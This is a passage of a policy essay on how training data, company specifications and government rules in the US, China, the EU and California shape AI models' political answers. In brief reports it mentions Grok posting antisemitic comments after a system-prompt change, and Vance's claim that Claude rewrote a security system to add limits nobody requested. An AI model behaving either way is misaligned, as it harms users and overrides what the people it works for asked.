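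OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. The company also collects public feedback and decides what to do with it. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users for the February 2025 version.

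The Spec applies to post-training and to answers. OpenAI intended the first version, published in 2024, as guidelines for researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It contains no rules about which web pages to collect or filter out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

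### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they generally prefer to cultivate good judgement, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They concede that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. An outsider will therefore find it harder to tell whether an answer to a political question breaks the constitution than whether it breaks one of OpenAI's rules.

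Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and, like professionals who serve the public, generally not volunteer its own opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust this default. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic said it wants Claude to be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum".

But the constitution is not neutral about democracy. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone gain power through fraud, coercion or evading constitutional limits. Anthropic thus favors balance on ordinary disputes but takes a position on how people may acquire power, roughly as Rawls does.

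The lead authors are Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and Chris Olah, all of Anthropic. They also credit "several Claude models" as authors and thank external reviewers. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

Anthropic's constitution influences training more directly than a rulebook for human raters would. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers. This data mainly adds text and feedback after pre-training. Like OpenAI's Spec, the constitution has no rules for choosing web pages.

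### Google and Meta

In its public guidelines for the Gemini app, Google asks for a balanced account of several viewpoints on contested subjects unless the user requests a particular one. Google publishes the guidelines under the company's name and lists no individual authors. In March 2024, it began restricting which election questions Gemini would answer, calling this a precaution. Under OpenAI's rule, such a refusal would count as an agenda. Google's guidelines and restrictions apply to the app's answers and do not determine what the underlying model learns about elections.

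Meta is unusual in having publicly blamed the training data. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the types of training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", but didn't say whether it had changed the pre-training data or only the later training.

The people Meta has consulted include Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued the company after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Under a settlement in August 2025, he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Meta did not announce a comparable adviser from the political left.

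### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk's company xAI has tried to influence the politics of its Grok models at several stages. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI's instructions to the workers who helped train Grok warned them about "woke ideology". A company can also change a model's answers immediately by editing its system prompt, the text the model receives before each conversation. In July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". The company deleted that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

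Musk's plan for pre-training was much more ambitious. On 20 June 2025 he announced that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which might be renamed Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*). Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to reply with "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). Presumably, his existing followers were the most likely to reply.

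Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge* reports that the AI scholar Gary Marcus compared the plan to Orwell's *1984*. Musk has a point about errors, since every web corpus contains false claims, and other developers also use models to rewrite text. The problem is that the rewriting model can also be wrong.

Suppose a corpus contains a million statements, of which 20,000 are false. A model corrects 80% of the false statements but also makes 1% of the true ones false. That leaves 4,000 old errors and adds 9,800 new ones, so the total falls from 20,000 to 13,800. However, most of the remaining errors now come from a single model, and a new model trained on the corpus would not be exposed to the true statements they replaced. In accounts of a disputed founding, an "error" may be an interpretation that the model's owner dislikes, so the number of errors also depends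 on who counts them.

In late October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok generates. *Elon Musk Just Released His Own 'Anti-Woke' Wikipedia* (Rumage, 2025) describes it as reflecting conservative views and notes criticism of its sourcing and accuracy. Prospect calls it a "fork" of Wikipedia, meaning it uses Wikipedia's openly licensed text as a template, and compares it with Ruwiki, a pro-Russian fork. Musk had promised that Grokipedia would "purge out the propaganda". Grok learned heavily from Wikipedia, so Musk's plan relies on a model to correct one of its main sources. 404 Media contrasts the site with Wikipedia, where volunteers argue over changes.

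Musk's posts are evidence of an intention, and Grokipedia shows that xAI can produce a rewritten encyclopedia, but neither shows that xAI trained a Grok model on rewritten text. The company's model card for Grok 4, a short technical summary from August 2025, lists "internally generated data" among the sources for pre-training, which could equally mean rewritten history or mathematics exercises. Other developers might also collect Grokipedia from the open web, and its encyclopedic style should help it pass their quality filters.

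### How companies test for even-handedness

Companies' commitments to neutrality have changed with little notice. In January 2025 OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, though the company still called objectivity a goal, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). That autumn, after the White House imposed its neutrality requirement on contractors, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

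The table compares the results of these two tests with the figures Meta published for Llama 4. All of them are for models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Company | What it scores | Who grades the answers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether requests from opposite sides get equally good answers, whether answers acknowledge opposing views, and refusals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Even-handed on 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |
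| OpenAI | Personal opinions, one-sided coverage, inflaming or dismissing the user's view, and refusals | GPT-5 | Bias about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models |
| Meta | Refusals and strongly slanted answers | Not published | Refusals down from 7% for Llama 3.3 to under 2% for Llama 4 |

Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. It released the test so that others could repeat it, and its own model did not come first. Llama 4 refused 9% of Anthropic's requests but under 2% of Meta's, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without seeing the questions.

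To test ChatGPT for political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, phrasing each topic five ways, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that the company never defines bias. It argues that the test is less about whether answers are true than about whether the model acts as if it had opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side.

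OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers had nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 was about politics, the rate among political answers could be as high as 2%.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, checked 16 models from six developers against the companies' written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79% of the time but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since released its own, fuller set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe. Checks like these don't measure whether the rules themselves are right.

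A model can get a perfect score on a paired test and still leave out something important. Suppose someone asks it for one essay arguing that the founding of the museum's republic was democratic and another arguing that it wasn't. If the essays are equally long, polite and well argued, the pair counts as even-handed, though both may leave out the voting ban. A language model grading the essays is unlikely to notice the omission if it never learned about the ban either. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly. Members of the minority might well notice the omission if the survey includes them.

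The tests also focus on American disputes. In the audits by Waight and colleagues, models from the same companies described China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. A test that uses only English questions from US party platforms could not detect this.

### What companies disclose about training text

Apart from what laws now require, companies typically describe their pre-training data in a paragraph or two. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models lists public web pages, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and text generated by models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives a similar list. Meta is more specific about one source, disclosing that Llama 4 learned from public Facebook and Instagram posts. The cards mention filtering but do not list the websites, the filters' thresholds or how often each source appears, so nobody outside the companies could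 use them to find out whether the museum's page was included.

Anyone can search Olmo 3's training corpus for a page and, if it is missing, rerun the published filters to see which one removed it. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025, offers similar access. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them non-English, in more than 1,800 languages. They also applied websites' current robots.txt rules to older crawls, so a newspaper that blocks crawlers today is removed from the earlier data too. Since neutral outlets block crawlers most often, this probably makes the remaining news more partisan. Researchers can measure that effect in Apertus but can only guess at the equivalent choices behind GPT or Claude.

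AI companies have been disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies out of 100, reported in December 2025 that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 since the previous year. Training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. xAI scored 14, but IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can disclose much more.

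### Reasons for secrecy

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The competitive reason is serious, because choosing data well takes a lot of expensive experimentation, and a rival who could read the details would get the results for free. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, and the public institutions that built Apertus don't have to recover their costs by selling a better model. But a company could publish what share of its political text comes from each country, language and type of publisher without revealing its data choices for mathematics or code, which probably matter more commercially.

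Legal risk is another motive for secrecy, though companies seldom mention it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and a detailed list of sources could help other copyright holders sue. That is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, since the same list would help people find out whether a company had used their work unlawfully.

Safety is a stronger reason to withhold filters than sources. Graf and colleagues warned that propagandists could learn from published filtering rules exactly what their text must satisfy. Releasing a full corpus would also spread the personal information in it further. Despite both problems, a company could still publish totals, let people check whether a given website is included, or give independent researchers confidential access to the rest.

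OpenAI publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can find out why a model responds as it does and can tell a bug from an intended feature. The same reasoning supports disclosing the training data. If ChatGPT leaves the voting ban out of its account of the founding, a reader can use the Spec to argue that the answer is wrong, but would need the training data to find out whether the model had ever learned about the ban.

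## What governments require of training data and model answers

Governments can force companies to disclose more than they would like, and can regulate which texts a model learns from and how it answers. The US federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. China checks both training text and answers before a chatbot is released to the public. The European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but mostly do not regulate the answers.

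### American purchasing rules

The federal rules began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

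Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under this principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily find out about them.

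The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write instructions for agencies. Its director issued them on 11 December, three weeks late, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). This memorandum, M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

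### What a vendor must show about training

Agencies must ask language model vendors for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Only the card would normally include information about training. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. The cards that companies already publish cover pre-training data in a paragraph or two, so a vendor could probably meet the minimum without revealing anything new about its sources.

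An agency may ask for more information, and Vought suggests it may need to for models used by the public. It can ask about anything done in pre-training or post-training that affects whether answers are factual, and about system prompts, content filters and bias test results. It can also ask which training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, for example by tuning it to pass China's tests.

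A vendor can answer all of these questions without listing websites or giving a filter's thresholds. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable. The vendor gives its answers to the agency, which does not have to publish them.

### Judgements a user asks for or can see

The exception for judgements the user prompted is easy to apply. For example, an official preparing for a debate can ask for the case against a tax and get a one-sided draft.

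The exception for judgements that are "readily accessible to the end user" is much broader. The order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specification, evaluations or similar documents. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone evade constitutional limits on power. That is a political judgement, but Anthropic publishes the document and so would seem to comply. By the same reasoning, a developer could sell an openly socialist or libertarian model. Such a model might still break the requirement that models be neutral tools, which has no exception, and neither Trump nor Vought explains how the two requirements fit together. Disclosure also helps only people who read it, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot inside another program may never see the developer's specification.

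The ban on built-in judgements covers only what developers do "intentionally". Most of the value selection that researchers have measured is unintended, such as when a blocklist removes inoffensive pages about gay people. The truth-seeking principle also covers unintended errors, such as an assistant falsely telling a user that everyone could vote in the first election of the museum's republic.

### How the Energy Department applies the rules

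Agencies write their own contract terms, which can be stricter than Vought's memorandum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, has the same title as the memorandum. The letter came out on 8 May, eight weeks after the deadline for new policies, and includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

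Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. The test is based on results, so a vendor could be in breach even if its model leans left only because the web does. The clause keeps the part of the exception that allows a model to depart from neutrality when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, but omits the part that excuses a slant the vendor has disclosed. The letter's definitions repeat the full exception, which leaves vendors unsure how much disclosure protects them.

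No model could follow the neutrality clause literally. If an assistant says the museum's republic barred a minority from voting, it puts the opposing view, that the minority chose not to vote, at a disadvantage. The same contract requires the vendor to promote factual answers. The clause does not rank the two duties, though officials will presumably put factual accuracy first.

The Department of Energy asks for somewhat more information about training than the memorandum's minimum. Its contracting officers should request a description of where the data came from and how the vendor manages it. Vendors must also give advance written notice of changes to training sources that are likely to affect factuality or neutrality, "to the extent known and disclosable". Many vendors resell a model that another company trained, and they may know little more about its training data than the department does.

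Vendors must test for ideological and demographic bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible, and recheck the model every year. If a vendor fails to correct a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions or end the contract. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says it excluded them because applying the policy to research is complex.

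### The argument over neutrality rules

Vice President JD Vance criticised AI developers in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that almost all the leading models come from people with very secular and very progressive views, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". He argued that unless they answer to the American people, they will embed their worldview in every response and filter what people see. As an example, he said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of the news coverage, notes that outlets reported this claim without further detail. Vance also called on Congress to legislate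 free-speech protections for the AI era.

Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (The New Republic, 5 December) that Vance had exempted "the one guy who's been caught doing it". There is good evidence that Musk's company has tried to change its model's politics. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Grok had new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased, and that users had noticed a shift to the right.

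The attempt only partly worked. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes a test in which the New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

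Vance is right that most models lean left on the questions researchers have asked them. The research does not show that developers' personal beliefs cause this, and the web text that models learn from also leans left.

Neutrality rules can be justified whatever developers believe. A tax office or a veterans' hospital serves people of every party, and they cannot switch to a competitor. The government is also the customer, so it can specify what it wants, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives and liberals approved of balanced answers nearly equally, which suggests that neutrality is achievable, at least in disputes about values. Tests for neutrality may also help a vendor discover a slant it never intended.

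The main objection is that the rules let a government define neutrality. Trump's order describes DEI as a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Social scientists study both and disagree about how much they explain. If an assistant summarises research on racial discrimination in hiring, officials could disagree about whether the answer is truth-seeking or DEI. A later president could name a different dogma, such as nationalism or free-market economics, and leave the rest of the order unchanged.

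Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that models usually summarise informed expert views well on climate and economic policy. He says Republicans hear these answers as left-wing because their party has taken positions that contradict the experts. Krugman opposes that party, and his argument doesn't apply to disputes about values, such as abortion. But it shows how the two principles can conflict. When the evidence favours one party's claim, an assistant cannot both report the evidence accurately and treat the two parties' claims alike.

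Vendors also have a reason to be more cautious than the text requires. The agency judges whether a vendor has broken the rules, and if it ends the contract for that reason, the vendor pays for removing the model. A developer that sells similar models to agencies and the public might soften an answer for everyone to keep one customer. Citizens have less leverage, because the order creates no right they could enforce in court if an agency's chatbot misled them.

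The memorandum limits the danger by not setting an official list of questions or a pass mark. The Energy Department's clause goes further by referring to test suites that the government defines or approves, and whoever writes the questions in them will largely decide what neutrality means in practice.

### China's rules for training text and answers

China's government does not claim to be neutral. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

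Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Democracy is one of the 12 values on the Communist Party's official list. Developers therefore don't have to reject this contested concept, but the party decides what it means. Explaining democracy as competitive elections that can remove the ruling party could count as a call to overthrow the system.

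Under Article 7, which covers training, developers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A draft from April 2023 would have made them guarantee those qualities, which nobody could do for a web corpus. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Regulators can ask them to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how they labelled it.

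In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document explaining how to test a corpus, which the measures do not do. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps most of the document's approach. Two companion standards cover the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data and of data labelling. Standards with the "GB/T" prefix are formally voluntary, but they are hard for a developer to ignore because it has to show regulators an assessment of this kind to register a public service.

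The 2024 document requires developers to assess a source before collecting from it, and to collect nothing from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". They must check again after collection, with the same limit. Suppose a newspaper's archive has 100,000 articles and 6,000 of them describe banned protests. The developer has to exclude the whole archive, including the 94,000 articles on other subjects. Developers also must not use information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, and those who use foreign text should combine it with a reasonable amount of domestic text.

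Developers then filter what they have collected, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The 2024 document sets these minimum requirements for testing the corpus and the finished model:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training text, scanned by software | 10% of the corpus | At least 98% acceptable |
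| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An item of training text is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern violations of core socialist values, and nine concern discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex or age. The others cover commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for services like medical advice. Many of the restrictions would be uncontroversial elsewhere. The eight on socialist values turn the procedure into political control, because they put criticism of the state on the same list as terrorism and pornography.

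Sampling cannot remove every forbidden account of an event. If one document in a million describes a massacre the government denies, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of including such a document. A corpus of a billion documents could pass the software check with about 20 million unacceptable documents in it. The keyword list, which needs at least 10,000 entries, probably does more to exclude particular subjects. Even so, a Chinese model may well have learned facts that never appear in its answers.

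Tests of a model's answers are meant to catch what the filters miss. The model has to answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and national heroes in a way the assessors will accept, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything sensitive. Regulators do some testing themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, often about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping.

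These rules could help explain why Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek much more favourable to China than GPT-4o. How much the rules themselves contribute is unknown, because Chinese web text contains so much state-coordinated media that a model trained on it without a political filter would probably lean the same way.

### The European summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The requirement, which also covers free, open models, has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not prescribe a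 view of history or require general-purpose models to be politically neutral.

In July 2025 the Commission published a template for the summary, which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe what their crawlers collected and when, and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text written by other models. For crawled text, they must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they scraped from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

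This list is the most useful part for anyone interested in civic content. A researcher could use it to see which large newspapers, ministries and party websites a commercial developer had crawled, and could match it against ratings of news outlets, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did with robots.txt files. The museum's three pages would almost certainly be missing from the list, even if the developer had used them.

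The list also doesn't show how much each site contributed to training. The ranking depends on what the developer scraped, so a site could appear near the top even if a quality filter later discarded most of its pages. Nor does the list distinguish a site whose pages the developer repeated seven times from one whose pages it used once. Developers report the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens. That band would put Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens in the same category as a corpus three thousand times smaller.

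In the template, developers describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. They do not have to give the rules they use to separate good pages from bad, even though these rules discard far more text. This reflects the summary's purpose, which, according to the AI Act's preamble, is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. To protect trade secrets, the summary is meant to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. A newspaper can therefore get a fairly good idea of whether a developer took its articles, but a historian cannot learn how much of a model's material on the newspaper's country came from them.

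### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (signed in September 2024) has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address at least 12 topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several of them, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

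Developers also have to say whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. This requirement comes closer to covering filters than anything in the EU's template. However, a developer might satisfy it by writing "we removed low-quality pages to improve performance", which would not tell readers whose pages were removed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

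xAI, whose owner Vance exempted from his criticism, is trying to overturn the law. It sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process. Its speech claim concerns being forced to publish information, which is a different matter from whether the Constitution protects the choice of training text itself.

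In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) notes that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

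California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose between products (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). American courts generally allow more regulation of commercial speech than of political speech, so much may depend on whether the judges agree. The state has a strong case if a summary of training data is like a list of ingredients, but xAI's case would be stronger if the court saw the summary as a forced statement on a political controversy or as a way to expose trade secrets.

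Outside groups have urged a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law for reasons beyond helping consumers choose products. Researchers and two AI policy organisations argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions later used to evaluate the model. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) because large companies control information about how their models work, and people need that information as citizens as well as consumers.

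The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that it had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

### Control over sources, answers and disclosure

| Rules | Training sources | Answers | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts | No source banned | Must be truthful and neutral in models that agencies buy | Documents for the agency, with training details mostly optional |
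| China | Whole sources excluded above the 5% limit, and blocked information banned | Must avoid 31 risks, including violations of core socialist values | Details for regulators on request |
| European Union | Copyright and other general laws apply, with no political test | No neutrality rule | Public summary with the largest crawled domains |
| California | No source banned by AB 2013 | No rule in AB 2013 | Public summary on at least 12 topics |

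China's rules give a government the most power over what models learn, because they cover both the training data and the answers. The American rules influence answers through government purchasing, so a developer can avoid them by not selling to agencies. Under the European and Californian rules, a developer can train a heavily slanted model as long as it publishes an accurate summary of its training data.

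Suppose an assistant leaves the voting ban out of its account of the republic's founding. If the Energy Department had bought the model and kept getting such misleading answers in its work, it could make the vendor correct them at no extra cost. A European reader could check whether the developer had crawled the country's main newspapers, and a Californian could read why the developer had cleaned its data. None of them could learn from the required documents that a language threshold or a quality filter had removed the museum's page. Chinese regulators can ask for more detail, but they test for text that should have been removed, and the 31 risks do not include the loss of a true account.

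## Letting citizens, communities and public institutions choose

Democracies have argued for much longer about who may decide what children learn about their society than about who may decide what AI systems learn. The political philosopher Amy Gutmann made the question about children central to *Democratic Education*, first published in 1987. Her answer is a useful test for the arrangements that now give outsiders a say in what models learn or how they answer. Two AI companies have consulted members of the public, volunteers have assembled a multilingual corpus, and libraries and governments have begun to build their own corpora. Participants chose texts in some of these projects and rules in others, while in others they only said which answers they preferred.

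### Gutmann on who may shape future citizens

Gutmann divides authority over education among parents, citizens and professional educators, and gives none of them the final word on everything. In *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), a short restatement of the theory, she disagrees with philosophers who want the state to teach one shared idea of the good life, observing that societies united in that way have always been repressive. She also disagrees with those who want schools to stay neutral between ways of life, because she thinks this wrongly imposes neutrality on citizens who also care about civic virtue.

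Gutmann proposes that citizens decide together what to pass on, provided that the next generation will be able to decide for itself. Two principles that bind majorities follow from this condition. Nonrepression forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and forms of society. Nondiscrimination forbids excluding any child from an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics. Nonrepression requires schools to teach virtues such as truthfulness and toleration, so Gutmann does not claim that it is neutral.

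If the parliament of the museum's country voted by a large majority to make schools teach pride in the republic's founding, Gutmann would allow it. But she would not allow it to forbid teachers to mention the voting ban, because pupils could then no longer weigh the argument that the founding was only half democratic. Her example of a good history lesson is a Brooklyn class that debated whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima. The teacher kept asking "How do you know?", and most students tried out more than one position.

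The two principles apply fairly well to language models. Removing every page about the voting ban from a corpus is repressive in Gutmann's sense, whoever orders it. A model that explains the constitution well in English but badly in the minority's language would violate the principle of nondiscrimination if schools relied on it.

Gutmann's division of authority is much harder to transfer to AI models. A school system belongs to citizens who can vote out the people who run it, but the users of one model may live in a hundred countries and share no elected government. Most of them are also adults. Gutmann thinks that people who were governed as children must have a right to govern themselves as adults, so nobody has the authority over an adult user that a teacher has over a pupil. For adults, a choice among several models may matter more than a vote on one.

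None of this gives the developer the right to decide. Gutmann's book, quoted in *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education*, argues that enforcing any moral ideal of education without citizens' consent "subverts democracy". That would cover even an ideal as attractive as human rights. Her 1993 article also opposes giving exclusive authority to "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability". She was not writing about AI companies, but a company that settled disputed questions of history in private would fit that description.

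### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write rules for a model. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the two organisations recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not also match it by race because the survey company's tools did not allow this. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because without this requirement participants in the pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

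The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add statements of their own, and they contributed 1,127. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no constitution could satisfy, which left 275.

To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that agrees. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and this put the threshold at 0.723. Here is how the rule would treat three invented statements if group A held 65% of the participants, about its real share:

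| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | Left out |
| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | Left out |

Either group can block a statement that most participants like, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is too simple when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the scoring rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose people in the museum's country vote on whether an AI should call the founding democratic. The once-excluded minority, 5% of the participants, all vote no and everyone else votes yes. If the software spreads the minority evenly over two groups, agreement is 95% in each, the score is 0.90 and the statement passes. If it puts them in a group of their own, the score is zero and the statement fails.

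By the team's count, the participants' rules and the company's overlapped in about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, lists some of the rejected statements. Few participants agreed with the statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare both failed because the groups disagreed. The method therefore leaves out the political disputes on which a developer most needs guidance.

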